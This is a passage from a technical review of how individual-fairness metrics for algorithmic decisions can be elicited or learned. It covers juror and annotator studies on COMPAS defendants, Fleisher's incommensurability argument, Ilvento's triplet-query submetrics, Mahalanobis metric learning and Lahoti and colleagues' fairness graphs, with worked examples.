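The former jurors differed widely in what they did with the same rating:

| Rated likelihood of another crime | Average share granted bail | Lowest respondent | Highest respondent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 99.6% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Unlikely | 96.6% | 77.9% | 100% |
| Neither | 84.7% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Likely | 43.1% | 0% | 95.6% |
| Extremely likely | 18.9% | 0% | 76.5% |

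Among defendants they considered extremely likely to reoffend, some respondents granted bail to nobody, while another granted it to 76.5%. The data can't show whether respondents meant different things by "extremely likely" or disagreed about how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail.

These are ratings of individual risk, not of similarity. Wang and colleagues also paid a bonus for each bail decision that matched whether the defendant reoffended, and deducted money for each that didn't. This encouraged respondents to predict reoffending accurately, which is different from considering who deserves equal treatment.

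*Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026) asked annotators directly whether two people were similar, but only for a yes-or-no answer. Ten annotators judged 500 pairs of black defendants from the COMPAS data, and ten judged 500 pairs of white defendants. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.55 for the black defendants and 0.51 for the white defendants. Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If yes and no were equally common, these values would mean that two annotators gave the same answer about three-quarters of the time.

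Shah's other experiment comes closer to asking for a distance. Sixty respondents, half black and half white, each judged 200 pairs of defendants whom the study already classed as similar. For each pair, they saw both defendants' risk scores and said whether the gap was acceptable. Agreement was lower here, with a kappa of 0.40 among black respondents and 0.43 among white respondents. Shah also estimated a cutoff for each respondent, below which they accepted at least 90% of the gaps. The middle half of these cutoffs ran from 0.02 to 0.10 among black respondents and from about 0.04 to 0.18 among white respondents, roughly a fivefold range for both groups. If the Lipschitz condition used these cutoffs as distances, it would depend heavily on which respondent supplied them.

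A third experiment is harder to interpret. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) showed 234 people pairs of defendants. An algorithm had matched the defendants in each pair as highly similar, but a risk model had labelled one "low-risk" and the other "high-risk". In one pair, both had 15 previous arrests, but one had a single conviction and the other had two. Participants called the different labels fair in 54% to 58% of their answers, depending on which features they saw. They may have disagreed about each pair, or they may have agreed that about half the pairs weren't really similar, in which case the algorithm matched those pairs wrongly.

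All this evidence comes from former jurors, annotators and members of the public. Specialists might agree with each other more, but we can't assume they do. Ilvento's main model assumes either that there is one judge or that all the judges agree.

### Professions that score people

Many professions give people numerical scores. Examiners mark essays out of 100, midwives score newborns from 0 to 10, and lenders use credit scores. If an expert can score each person, the difference between two people's scores gives the distance between them. This avoids much of the difficulty that worries Ilvento. For 200 people, the expert gives 200 scores instead of 19,900 distances, and the resulting distances are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. Wang's respondents took an average of 71 minutes to assess 200 defendants, or about 21 seconds each, including the questions about bail and confidence.

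This is a good reason to doubt that similarity is impossible to quantify. But the scores still have to be converted into limits on how differently people can be treated. The simplest way to convert a five-point scale is to make each step worth 0.25. In the table above, however, the average bail rate falls by only 3 percentage points between "extremely unlikely" and "unlikely", and by almost 42 between "neither" and "likely". Compared with the respondents' average practice, a limit of 25 points per step would be far looser at one end of the scale and stricter in the middle. Their practice may not be fair, but the scores alone don't show what would be. The scores also place everyone on a single line, as credit scores do.

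### Is there a correct number?

Fleisher's argument goes further than the others because it would apply even if experts were perfectly consistent and agreed about everything. He argues that some values are incommensurable, meaning no common measure lets people trade one off against another in a straightforward way. If a task involves such values, no metric can represent similarity accurately.

Fleisher's example is a university choosing between two applicants, Bridget and Claire. Both have a grade average of 3.8 and an SAT score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, and Claire has won science competitions. The committee cares about both community and intellectual achievement, and it can't decide. Then it learns that Claire has retaken the SAT and scored 1320. Fleisher says the committee could reasonably remain undecided. But if the applicants had been exactly equal before, even a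 small improvement should have put Claire ahead. So they can't have been equal, even though neither was better.

Philosophers disagree about how to describe such cases. Ruth Chang adds a fourth relation, parity, to the usual three of better, worse and equal, while John Broome thinks it is indeterminate how the options compare. Fleisher thinks his argument works on either view.

To apply it to metrics, Fleisher introduces Alice, the ideal applicant. Here A is Alice, B is Bridget, C is Claire with her old score and C+ is Claire with her new one. Because the committee can't choose between Bridget and Claire, he sets d(A, B) = d(A, C). Because the committee still can't choose after Claire's new score, he also sets d(A, B) = d(A, C+). But the new score brings Claire closer to the ideal, so d(A, C+) < d(A, C). No three distances can satisfy all three conditions.

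The weak point is the two equalities. The retake was meant to show that being unable to choose between two applicants doesn't make them equal, so it is odd to infer from the committee's indecision that they are equally far from Alice. Without the equalities, suitable distances are easy to find. Bridget could be 0.30 from Alice and 0.05 from Claire with either of Claire's scores. Claire could be 0.30 from Alice before the retake and 0.29 after it, with the two versions of Claire 0.01 apart. The university could then give Bridget a 50% chance of admission and Claire 50% with her old score or 51% with her new one. This satisfies the Lipschitz condition, which doesn't require the metric to show which applicant is better.

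Fleisher could reply that these numbers are arbitrary. Nothing about volunteering and science prizes makes the distance between Bridget and Claire 0.05 rather than 0.15. This part of his argument seems right, and it matters for the plan to consult experts, because averaging many opinions reduces error only if there is a correct answer. Without one, society can still choose a metric, but it would be making a decision rather than estimating a true value. The argument is weaker for lending, where the chance of repayment gives a single basis for comparison, than for admissions, where a university pursues several aims at once.

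A regulator could try to avoid the arbitrary choice by accepting a range. If reasonable judges put Bridget and Claire anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15 apart, limiting the difference in their chances to 0.05 would respect every judge's view. But suppose the range starts at 0 both before and after Claire's retake. The cautious choice then requires Bridget and Claire to have the same chance in both cases, so Claire's better score can't improve hers. The same happens if a judge who gives yes-or-no answers says that Bridget deserves exactly the same treatment as Claire in both cases. Fleisher sees a similar drawback in his own suggestion of replacing the metric with a partial ranking of similarity. Bridget would have to tie with both versions of Claire, even though Claire's application has clearly improved.

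## Can a metric be learned from easier questions?

A loan officer who can't say how far apart two applicants are may still be able to say which of them is more like a third applicant. Several researchers keep the numerical metric of Dwork and colleagues, so the Lipschitz condition still applies, but work out the numbers from answers to easier questions like this.

Ilvento relies on a "fairness arbiter", a fair-minded person who has no explicit biases and knows enough about the task to judge who is similar to whom. Each question involves only a few people. In most questions, called triplet queries, she decides whether person a is more similar to b or to c. In a few, called real-valued queries, she gives a numerical distance. If she judges a to be more similar to b than to c, any distances she gives must also place a closer to b than to c.

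### Estimates that err on the low side

Only overestimated distances break the Lipschitz condition, since an underestimate just restricts the lender more than necessary. Ilvento therefore looks for a submetric, an estimate that never overstates a distance by more than a small stated error, α. If α is 0.05, a lender that obeys the submetric exceeds the true limit for any pair by at most five points. The lender can remove this excess by subtracting 0.05 from every estimate and using 0 wherever the result would be negative. Setting every distance to 0 also gives a submetric, but a useless one, because the lender must then treat all applicants the same. So Ilvento also measures how many pairs keep a reasonable fraction of their true distance.

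Her submetric starts from one person, r, whom she calls a representative. The estimated distance between x and y is the difference between their distances from r:

d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|.

If x is 0.2 from r and y is 0.7 from r, the triangle inequality requires x and y to be at least 0.5 apart. The estimate depends on that inequality, even though the definition of individual fairness doesn't. If an arbiter gave the same two distances from r but judged x and y to be only 0.1 apart, the estimate of 0.5 would be five times too high.

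The estimate can also be far too low. If x and y are each 0.3 from r, the estimated distance between them is 0, so the lender has to give them identical chances. They may be nearly alike, or they may differ from r in opposite ways and be as much as 0.6 apart.

In the earlier example of three loan applicants, this can hurt A. The true distances are 0.1 between A and B, 0.3 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C. With B as the representative, the estimated distance between A and C is 0.2. Under the lender's original costs, A's best approval probability then falls from 0.4 to 0.2, below B's, which stays at 0.3. C's stays at 0, and the expected loss rises from 1.3 to 1.5. With A as the representative, all three distances are exact, so the best approval probabilities don't change.

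### Sorting before measuring

With one representative, r, and 1,000 applicants, the arbiter could give 999 distances from r. Ilvento replaces most of these numbers with triplet queries, which she uses to sort the applicants by their distance from r. To place a new person in the list, the arbiter says whether that person or the one in the middle of the list is more similar to r. The answer rules out half the list, and the next question compares the new person with the middle of the remaining half. Sorting N people this way takes on the order of N log N questions, or about 9,000 for 1,000 applicants.

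The arbiter then gives the distances from r to the first and last people in the list. If these differ by no more than α, everyone in between gets the smaller distance as a label. Otherwise, the method splits the list in half and repeats the step on each half.

Suppose α is 0.1 and eight people are at distances 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.12, 0.30, 0.33, 0.60 and 0.62 from r. The first and last distances differ by 0.57, which is more than α, so the list splits in half. The closest four people range from 0.05 to 0.12, so they all get the label 0.05. The other four range from 0.30 to 0.62, so their half splits again, and the resulting pairs get the labels 0.30 and 0.60. This rounding causes the error α. The person at 0.12 is now labeled 0.05, so her estimated distance from the person at 0.30 is 0.25, although their distances from r differ by only 0.18.

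The number of real-valued queries is on the order of 1/α or log N, whichever is larger. For 1,000 applicants and an α of 0.05, 1/α is 20 and log N is about 10, so the arbiter gives dozens of numbers instead of 999. Sorting the 7,214 defendants in the COMPAS file would take about 86,000 triplet queries. At a minute each, that is about nine months of full-time work, while judging every pair would take more than 200 years.

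### How many representatives?

A second representative can correct some of the estimates that are too low. Suppose x and y are each 0.3 from r, but x is 0.1 from another representative, s, and y is 0.5 from s. The estimates of the distance between x and y are then 0 using r and 0.4 using s. Ilvento takes the larger, which is closer to the true distance because neither estimate exceeds it. She proves that if a representative is within 0.05 of either person in a pair, the estimate for that pair falls short by at most 0.1.

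Ilvento suggests choosing representatives at random and shows that the number needed depends on how tightly people cluster. In her example of points in a square, 31% of the points have at least 4% of all points within a distance of 0.1. Her formula then gives 156 representatives for 95% confidence. This guarantees only that each point in that 31% is within 0.3 of a representative, so an estimate could still fall short by 0.6. Sorting 1,000 applicants around 156 representatives also takes about 1.4 million triplet queries, nearly three times the number of pairs.

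This is less serious than it looks. Ilvento describes her guarantees as conservative, and choosing each new representative based on the earlier ones may work better. The number of representatives also doesn't grow with the population, so the method saves more work in larger groups. The arbiter still gives few numerical answers, because Ilvento merges the sorted lists before asking for any. This merging requires the arbiter to answer another type of question, whether a and b are further apart than x and y.

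However, the finished submetric may reverse some of the arbiter's comparisons, because it underestimates some distances more than others. She may have said that a is closer to b than to c, while the submetric puts a closer to c. This doesn't violate the Lipschitz condition, but Ilvento still finds it uncomfortable, and gives the example of a tax system that treats the richest and the poorest alike but the middle class differently.

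### Answers that are too close to call

Real people can't make arbitrarily fine distinctions, so Ilvento also analyses a version in which the arbiter may answer "too close to call". The arbiter gives this answer whenever two distances differ by no more than a small amount, α_L. When they differ by at least a larger amount, α_H, she gives the true answer. For differences in between, she may give either answer. Her numerical answers may also be wrong by up to α_H.

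Sorting now produces sets of people whose distances from r she can't tell apart, and she gives one number for each set. If α_L is 0.05, there are only about 20 sets, whether the lender has 1,000 applicants or a million.

This approach loses accuracy. A person's label may be off by up to α_H because she shares it with others in her set, and by up to another α_H because the number is wrong. Each label can therefore be off by 2α_H, and an estimated distance, which combines two labels, by 4α_H. If α_H is 0.1, an estimate may be 0.4 too high, and a cautious lender that subtracts 0.4 from every estimate has to treat many quite different people identically.

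Ilvento didn't try the method on human arbiters. Ilvento warns that an arbiter who compares hundreds of people with the same representative could give answers distorted by anchoring, the tendency to judge everything in relation to a reference point.

### Distances computed from a record

Other researchers assume that the metric follows a particular formula, so that learning it means finding a limited number of weights. The usual choice is Mahalanobis distance, which resembles straight-line distance but weights the features and takes account of how they combine. For two people who differ by u in one feature and v in another, it is

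√(m₁u² + 2m₁₂uv + m₂v²),

where the weights must never make the expression under the root negative. With m₁ and m₂ at 1 and m₁₂ at 0, this is ordinary straight-line, or Euclidean, distance.

Suppose the features are income and debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars. One applicant earns $50,000 and owes $10,000, another earns $60,000 and owes $20,000, and a third earns $60,000 and owes nothing. The straight-line distance from the first applicant to each of the others is 1.41. If m₁₂ is −1 instead of 0, the distance depends only on income minus debt. The first applicant is then at distance 0 from the second, because that difference is the same for both, and at distance 2 from the third. The metric has three weights for two features and 210 for 20 features.

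Wang and colleagues tried three existing methods for finding the weights, using their former jurors' ratings of how likely defendants were to reoffend. Large Margin Nearest Neighbor pulls defendants with the same rating together and keeps others out of their neighbourhood. Mahalanobis Metric for Clustering treats defendants with the same rating as similar pairs and spreads other pairs apart. Both methods ignore the order of the ratings, so they treat a 1 as no closer to a 2 than to a 5. Least Squared-residual Metric Learning uses triplets, which are comparisons such as "a defendant rated 2 is closer to one rated 3 than to one rated 5". Wang and colleagues derived the triplets from the ratings, without asking the jurors any triplet queries.

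They trained each method on 140 defendants, tested it on the other 60, and averaged the results over ten random splits. The learned metrics were slightly better than Euclidean distance at predicting a defendant's rating from the five most similar defendants, and clearly better at ordering triplets.

A further test used the COMPAS tool's own scores instead of human judgments. Euclidean distance put 40% of the triplets in the wrong order, compared with 38% for the best learned metric. For triplets in which the scores of b and c differed by more than four points, the figures were 35% and 30%. Wang and colleagues call this a large margin, but the results are uncertain by about three to four points. Random guessing would get 50% wrong, so the learned metric is still closer to guessing than to getting every triplet right.

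### Groups and pairs of comparable people

In *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*, Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020) assume that people in many fields agree more than they disagree about what is fair. They ask which people are comparable, meaning people who differ only in ways irrelevant to the task.

Their FACE method learns from groups of comparable people. It assumes that a person's features combine relevant attributes, sensitive attributes such as gender, and noise. Since the members of a comparable group have nearly the same relevant attributes, most of the variation among them should be due to the sensitive ones. FACE finds the directions in which the group varies most and gives them no weight. For example, if income and debt rise together among comparable applicants, FACE ignores differences along that shared trend but still counts differences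 in the gap between income and debt.

This goes wrong if the people in the group aren't really comparable, because FACE may then discard a difference that matters. Mukherjee and colleagues prove a limit on the error, which is the sum of two parts. One part shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people in the group. The other doesn't shrink with more data. It equals 1/(k − 1), where k is the variation due to sensitive attributes divided by the remaining variation. This part is 0.1 when k is 11 and 1 when k is 2. An error of 1 is the largest possible on this scale, so when k is 2 the limit guarantees nothing.

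Mukherjee and colleagues' EXPLORE method learns from yes-or-no answers about whether two people are comparable. It assumes the probability of a yes is 2/(1 + e^s), where s is the squared distance between them, and finds the weights that make the observed answers most likely. Under this model, the answer is always yes at distance 0 and yes half the time at a squared distance of about 1.1. They recommend EXPLORE when people disagree about who is comparable, and FACE when clean groups are available.

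In one experiment, the researchers applied both methods to word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers and reflect prejudices in the text used to build them. FACE treated 1,200 popular baby names as one comparable group. EXPLORE used 50,000 pairs of names as comparable and 50,000 pairs of positive and negative words as incomparable. The researchers then tested seven racist, sexist or otherwise unfair associations, such as one between European-American names and pleasant words. EXPLORE and the best version of FACE each removed five of the seven while keeping harmless associations, such as that of flowers with pleasantness. "Removed" means no longer statistically significant, so an association could remain in weaker form. With EXPLORE, the link between youth and pleasantness fell from 1.0 to 0.6 on a standardised scale.

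In another experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues used the metric from EXPLORE to train a fair classifier to predict whether each of 48,842 people in a census dataset earned more than $50,000. Its balanced accuracy, which gives both income groups equal weight, was 79.4%, compared with 82.9% for an ordinary classifier. But its predictions stayed the same in 98.7% of cases when only race and gender changed, compared with 86.5% for the ordinary classifier.

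Neither experiment used human judgments of who was comparable. For the census data, the researchers counted a man and a woman as comparable if they were in the same income bracket, and any two people as incomparable if they were in different brackets. This is convenient, but it bases similarity on the outcome the classifier predicts. A woman who earns $45,000 because her employer underpays her counts as incomparable with a man who earns $55,000 for the same work.

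### Triplets with mistakes

Olson and colleagues use only triplet queries and allow the experts to make mistakes. They assume a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, in which an expert's answer is less predictable when the two distances being compared are closer to equal. If the squared distance from a to b is 1 and from a to c is 2, an expert picks b as more similar to a 73% of the time. If the squared distances are 1 and 1.1, the expert picks b only 52% of the time.

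Gradient descent, the usual method for finding the best weights, improves a guess in small steps and may not converge quickly from a poor starting point. Olson and colleagues therefore begin with a rough estimate. For each person, they treat each triplet as a contest between two others over who is further from that person. They turn the results into a random walk that visits more distant people more often, and use the visit frequencies to estimate distances. A spectral method, which uses eigenvectors, converts these estimates into initial weights, and gradient descent refines them.

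They prove that, after T steps with n people, the error in the weights is at most a constant times e^(−T) + 1/n. The bound holds if the true metric is a Mahalanobis distance that depends on only a few combinations of features, and if the people are a random sample from a population without too many extreme cases. The proof also assumes that experts answer a fixed share of all possible triplets, which requires a lot of answers. The experiments used half of all triplets for 120 people. Even if the order of b and c doesn't matter, 120 people form about 840,000 triplets, but only 7,140 pairs. Far fewer triplets might be enough in practice, since the metrics in the experiments had fewer than 60 independent weights.

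Olson and colleagues, too, simulated the answers to these queries rather than asking real experts. For each dataset, including the real data on employment, credit card default and diabetes, they generated a random "true" metric and simulated the answers from it, so the answers followed the assumed model exactly. They then learned a metric from the answers, trained a classifier to be fair under it, and checked whether the classifier was also fair under the true metric.

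Their preferred measure looks for small changes to a person's features that make the classifier perform much worse, and averages the effect over many people. In the five datasets they highlight, the results under the two metrics differed by less than 1%. But the Lipschitz condition concerns every pair, so the worst case matters more than the average. An appendix gives the largest ratio of the difference in treatment to the distance between two people, where a higher ratio means less fair treatment:

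| Data | Worst ratio, learned metric | Worst ratio, true metric | Difference in the averaged measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 7.4 | 6.4 | 0.19% |
| Credit card default | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.46% |
| Diabetes | 2.4 | 2.5 | 0.14% |
| Synthetic, moderately correlated features | 13.6 | 26.1 | 0.31% |

In the credit card data, the learned metric made the classifier look less fair than it was. The synthetic example is more worrying, because the worst pair was treated almost twice as unequally as the learned metric indicated. Olson and colleagues point out that this ratio is unstable, since it depends on a single pair and a small error in a short distance can change it a lot. That is a good reason to prefer an average when comparing algorithms. But an average can hide how unequally the worst pair is treated, and the original definition was supposed to protect those two people.

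### From a learned distance to a limit on treatment

Even error-free triplet answers can't determine the scale of a metric. If every distance doubles, a is still closer to b than to c, but the lender is allowed to treat people twice as differently. This is why Ilvento's method needs at least a few real-valued answers.

Olson and colleagues can recover a scale without ratings because their model links distance to the frequency of mistakes. EXPLORE links it to the frequency of yes answers. But these scales measure how reliably people tell others apart. As with ratings, somebody still has to decide how much treatment may differ at each distance.

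### What no weighting can express

A Mahalanobis distance can capture some subtle judgments. If the record includes both SAT scores and whether a student is disadvantaged, suitable weights can put a disadvantaged student with a score of 1250 at distance 0 from a student with 1400 who isn't disadvantaged. But the weights can't account for a feature whose meaning reverses between groups. Dwork and colleagues give an example in which talented people choose engineering in one culture and finance in another.

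Suppose one column records a person's culture and another their field, each as 0 or 1. The two talented types differ by 1 in both columns, so putting them at distance 0 requires m₁ + 2m₁₂ + m₂ = 0. The two less talented types also differ in both columns, but in opposite directions, so putting them at distance 0 requires m₁ − 2m₁₂ + m₂ = 0. Adding the equations gives m₁ + m₂ = 0. Since neither weight can be negative, both must be 0, and so must m₁₂. The only metric that puts the two types in each pair at distance 0 therefore puts everybody at distance 0 from everybody else.

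An extra column could record whether each person chose the field that attracts talented people in their own culture. This would solve the problem, but someone has to know that the column is needed. Shah therefore treats the choice of features as part of the fairness standard, because the same weights mean something different when applied to other features. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that a suitable representation already exists, for example inside a trained neural network.

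Tsepenekas, Brugere and colleagues, in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, don't use one formula for everybody. They assume that distances within each group are known and ask experts only about pairs from different groups. To compare a new privileged student with a new disadvantaged one, their method matches each to the most similar student in a sample from the same group, then uses the expert's distance between those two matches. The same grades can therefore mean different things in different groups. However, the experts must give numbers, which the other methods try not to ask for, and finding the most similar student still relies on the record.

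No choice of weights can make up for a fact that is missing from the record. Ilvento's example is a college applicant who took a year away from school. If the application doesn't give the reason, an applicant who was ill and one who was suspended can have identical records, which makes every weighted distance between them 0. This is an underestimate, so it doesn't break the Lipschitz condition, but the college can't treat the two differently even if it should.

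Missing facts can also make a metric overestimate distances. Suppose illness lowered one student's grades, and an arbiter who knew this would put her at distance 0 from a classmate with higher grades. A metric based on grades puts them further apart, which allows the college to give her a much lower chance of admission. The only way to reduce that distance is to put less weight on grades for all applicants, including those whose grades reflect their ability.

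Testing a metric on people won't reveal this problem if they see only the record that the metric uses. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues with "low-risk" and "high-risk" defendants, participants saw only the features that the similarity function used, so they couldn't know what was missing, although they could object to how it used those features.

Ilvento would let arbiters ask for more information and record what they find, although she expects this to be expensive. The extra information would help with the people they compare directly. For everyone else, a computer has to predict the arbiters' judgments from the recorded features, and she accepts that these may not be enough. If arbiters agree with one another but no learning method can reproduce their judgments, she thinks this may mean the task always needs human oversight. She regards replacing human judgment in such cases as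 "a privilege and not a right".

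## How do pairs and classes judged alike replace the metric?

The methods of Ilvento, Mukherjee and Olson make the questions easier but still try to recover distances. Lahoti and colleagues instead ask an expert only which people are equally deserving, which they assume is much easier than saying how similar two people are. The answers form a fairness graph, a network that links people who should receive similar treatment. Lahoti and colleagues expect the graph to be subjective, noisy and full of gaps, and their method needs judgments about only a sample of the people in the training data.

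### Three ways to draw the links

Suppose five researchers apply for the same kind of job. Ann, Bob and Cath work in machine learning and have 2,400, 2,000 and 1,300 citations. Dan and Eve work on programming languages, where papers attract fewer citations, and have 1,100 and 200.

The most direct way to build the graph is to ask whether pairs of people are alike. A recruiter who knows both fields might say yes for Ann and Dan, Bob and Dan, and Cath and Eve, and no for Ann and Eve. The graph then has three links. It treats the pair that got a no the same as the six pairs nobody asked about, so a missing link doesn't mean that two people deserve different treatment, and the recruiter's no has no effect on what follows.

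The recruiter could also sort people into equivalence classes, sets of equally deserving people. If she puts Ann, Bob and Dan in one class and Cath and Eve in another, the graph links everyone within each class, giving four links from five decisions. Sorting saves more work in larger groups, since putting 1,000 people into five equal classes takes 1,000 decisions and produces 99,500 links. Ratings can also define the classes, with everybody who has the same rating in one class. But the graph doesn't show how close people are to a class boundary. If Bob only just made it into the upper class and Cath only just missed it, the graph has no link between them, while Bob has the same link to Ann as to Dan.

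Both methods require someone to compare people across fields. Lahoti and colleagues think this may be infeasible when the groups are very different, and that widespread bias can mislead even well-meaning judges. For such cases, they ask for a separate ranking within each group and link people from different groups who fall in the same quantile, such as the top 10%. With only five researchers, we can use halves instead. Ann and Bob are in the upper half of the machine learning list (rounding up) and Dan is in the upper half of the other list, so the graph links both Ann and Bob to Dan. It also links Cath to Eve, who are in the lower halves. It doesn't link Ann to Bob, because this type of graph only links people from different groups.

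The recruiter no longer has to compare a machine learning researcher with a programming language researcher, but she has to assume that the upper half of one list is as good as the upper half of the other. This assumption could fail just because the lists are short. Kearns, Roth and Wu (2017), in *Meritocratic Fairness for Cross-Population Selection*, also compare people by their rank within their own group, but they distinguish a candidate's rank in this year's pool from her rank in the whole field. This year's best applicant from one field might be mediocre in a typical year, while either of the top two from another might be the best in a typical year.

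The error can be large when the pool is small. If a researcher is in the middle of her field and has ten randomly drawn competitors, the share of them she outranks has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. With 1,000 competitors, it is less than 2 points. Kearns and colleagues prove that if a selection rule must almost never give a weaker candidate a better chance than a stronger one, it has to choose uniformly at random from everybody. If small violations are allowed, much better selections are possible, provided the pools are large. Quantile links are thus more reliable for thousands of defendants than for five applicants to a university department.

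### From links to a new description of each person

A fairness graph covers only some of the people in the training data and nobody who applies later. Lahoti and colleagues therefore use the graph to learn how to compute a new description of each person from their ordinary record. Their method, Pairwise Fair Representations, aims to give linked people similar descriptions while keeping as much of the record's information as possible. Any standard classifier can then use the new descriptions in place of the original records.

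The method starts by building another graph from the data alone. It links each person to their nearest neighbours by straight-line distance, leaving out protected attributes such as race. The strength of a link between neighbours x and y is

N(x, y) = e^(−‖x − y‖²/t),

where t controls how quickly the strength falls with distance. People who aren't neighbours get a strength of 0. In the fairness graph, the strength F(x, y) is 1 for linked people and 0 for everyone else.

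Let z(x) be the new description of person x, which is a short list of numbers. The method looks for the descriptions that minimise

(1 − w) Σ N(x, y)‖z(x) − z(y)‖² + w Σ F(x, y)‖z(x) − z(y)‖²,

where both sums run over all pairs. The first sum is large when neighbours in the data end up far apart, and the second is large when people linked in the fairness graph do. The number w, from 0 to 1, is the weight given to the fairness graph. At 0 the judgments have no influence, and at 1 only the judgments count.

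In the example of the five researchers, each record contains citations in thousands, c, and field, f, which is 1 for machine learning and 0 for programming languages. Field is treated like a protected attribute, so only citations determine the nearest neighbours. If each person is linked to one nearest neighbour and t is 1, the data graph joins Ann to Bob with strength 0.85, Cath to Dan with 0.96, and Dan to Eve with 0.44. The fairness graph has the three quantile links.

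Each new description is a weighted sum of the columns in the record. To keep the example simple, let it be a single number, z = ac + bf. The method then only has to choose a and b. With the weight at 0.5 and each pair counted once, the combined loss is

2.12a² + 3.49ab + 1.98b².

Setting a and b to 0 would make the loss 0, but only by giving everybody the same description. Lahoti and colleagues rule this out with a constraint, which in this example is a² + b² = 1. The best choice is then a = 0.69 and b = −0.72. In effect, the method deducts about 1,000 citations from anyone in machine learning, although nobody specified how large the difference between the fields was.

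| Researcher | Field | Citations (thousands) | z at weight 0 | z at weight 0.5 | z at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Machine learning | 2.4 | 1.88 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Bob | Machine learning | 2.0 | 1.51 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Cath | Machine learning | 1.3 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Dan | Programming languages | 1.1 | 1.03 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Eve | Programming languages | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

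Without the judgments, Dan is closest to Cath. With them, he moves between Ann and Bob, and Cath moves next to Eve.

With hundreds of columns, the calculation works the same way. For each graph, the method forms the Laplacian, L, a table with each person's total link strength on the diagonal and the strength of each link, with a minus sign, everywhere else. If X holds everyone's records, the solutions are the eigenvectors v of

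X((1 − w)L_N + wL_F)Xᵀ v = λv.

Each eigenvector is a set of coefficients like a and b, and its eigenvalue λ is the loss those coefficients produce. In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.30 and 3.80, and the method keeps the eigenvector for 0.30. To describe each person with ten numbers, it would keep the ten eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues.

The recruiter doesn't have to make any new judgments when a new applicant arrives. If Fay works on programming languages and has 900 citations, her description is 0.69 × 0.9, or 0.62, which puts her close to Bob.

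The constraint can still allow the method to give everyone the same description. Lahoti and colleagues first state it as a condition on the descriptions, but the version they solve constrains the coefficients instead. Suppose the record has a third column, which is 1 for everybody because all five researchers have a doctorate. If the method puts all its weight on this column, the coefficients satisfy the constraint and the loss is 0, but everyone gets the same description. Somebody has to remove such columns first, and a column that barely varies can cause nearly the same problem.

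Whether this method removes the metric is also debatable. The squared difference between two people's values of z is (0.69u − 0.72v)², where u and v are their differences in citations and field. This expands to a squared Mahalanobis distance with m₁ = 0.48, m₁₂ = −0.50 and m₂ = 0.52. The experts no longer supply numbers, but the method still computes the same type of distance as EXPLORE. It therefore also cannot account for features whose meaning reverses between groups, such as a degree in finance in the example of the two cultures. Lahoti and colleagues describe a non-linear version that might avoid this problem, but they test only the linear one.

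### What happened in the experiments?

Lahoti and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the new descriptions. They measured its accuracy by AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. They measured individual fairness by consistency, which for yes-or-no predictions is the share of linked pairs that get the same prediction. They also compared the groups' rates of false positives and false negatives.

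The first dataset simulates graduate admissions, with 600 applicants for training and 400 for testing. Each applicant has an academic score and a supplementary score that covers things like the SAT. The advantaged group's supplementary scores are one standard deviation higher on average because of coaching and retakes, which don't make anyone more likely to finish graduate school. An applicant succeeds if the two scores add up to at least 0 in the disadvantaged group, or at least 1 in the advantaged group.

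The fairness graph came from yes-or-no answers about 5,538 randomly sampled pairs, about 1.5% of the 360,000 possible combinations (counting each pair in both orders). Pairwise Fair Representations had the highest AUC of all the methods, beating even a classifier trained on the original data. It was also the most consistent on the version with three features, and its error rates were nearly equal between the groups. With only 600 pairs, one per applicant, its consistency was already 90% and its AUC 0.95.

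The answers came from a simulated oracle, made of two models that predict outcomes separately for each group. The answer was yes when two applicants' predicted chances fell in the same quantile. The links therefore contained the correction for inflated scores that the original data lacked, which makes the gain in accuracy less surprising. If the oracle matched one applicant with a second and the second with a third, it also matched the first with the third. Real judges may not be this consistent.

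On a version with 203 features, the method of Zemel and colleagues initially appeared more consistent because it accepted almost everybody, but its AUC was only about 0.55. Consistency, like the Lipschitz condition, is easy to satisfy by treating everyone the same, so it means little without a measure of accuracy.

The individuals in the Crime and Communities data are 1,993 American communities, and the task is to predict which are violent. The dataset labels 35% of majority-white communities as violent and 86% of the others. For the fairness graph, the researchers collected crime and safety reviews from the website Niche, where current and former residents give one to five stars. They grouped about 1,500 communities into equivalence classes by their average stars. They warn that the graph may favour African-American neighbourhoods, because residents tend to see their own neighbourhood as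 safe.

Only Pairwise Fair Representations improved consistency with this graph, but it lost some accuracy and treated neighbours in the data less alike, as one would expect when residents' opinions conflict with the crime labels. Lahoti and colleagues leave it to the application's designer to decide which should take priority. The method's error rates were nearly equal across groups, about as close as those from a method by Hardt and colleagues that adjusts a finished classifier solely to equalize them.

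With all the ratings, consistency on the crime data was 68%, so almost a third of linked pairs got opposite predictions. A classifier that labelled half the communities violent at random would score about 50%. With ratings for only 10% of the training communities, consistency fell to 59%, and the method needed 30% to 40% of the ratings to approach its best result. In one way, this is better than it sounds, because a link requires a rating at both ends, so 10% of the ratings leave only about 1% of the links.

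The experiment also used 8,803 records from the COMPAS data. The researchers thought it virtually impossible for a judge to compare black defendants with others without bringing in historical bias, so they used quantile links instead. They ranked the defendants in each group by COMPAS's own risk scores, and justified this by describing the scores as "within-group scores" that nobody should compare across groups. But Northpointe (2012), the maker of COMPAS, lists correctional populations, such as jail or prison inmates, as the options for scaling its scores, rather than racial groups. This weakens the researchers' reason for treating the scores as incomparable, but it doesn't change the links, because they ranked black defendants and others separately.

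The error rates and the rates of positive predictions were again nearly equal between the groups, as expected when the links join people of the same rank in each group. But on accuracy and consistency, the method did about as well as the other methods for learning fair descriptions. Lahoti and colleagues' summary that it is consistently best on individual fairness "by a substantial margin" therefore doesn't fit their COMPAS results.

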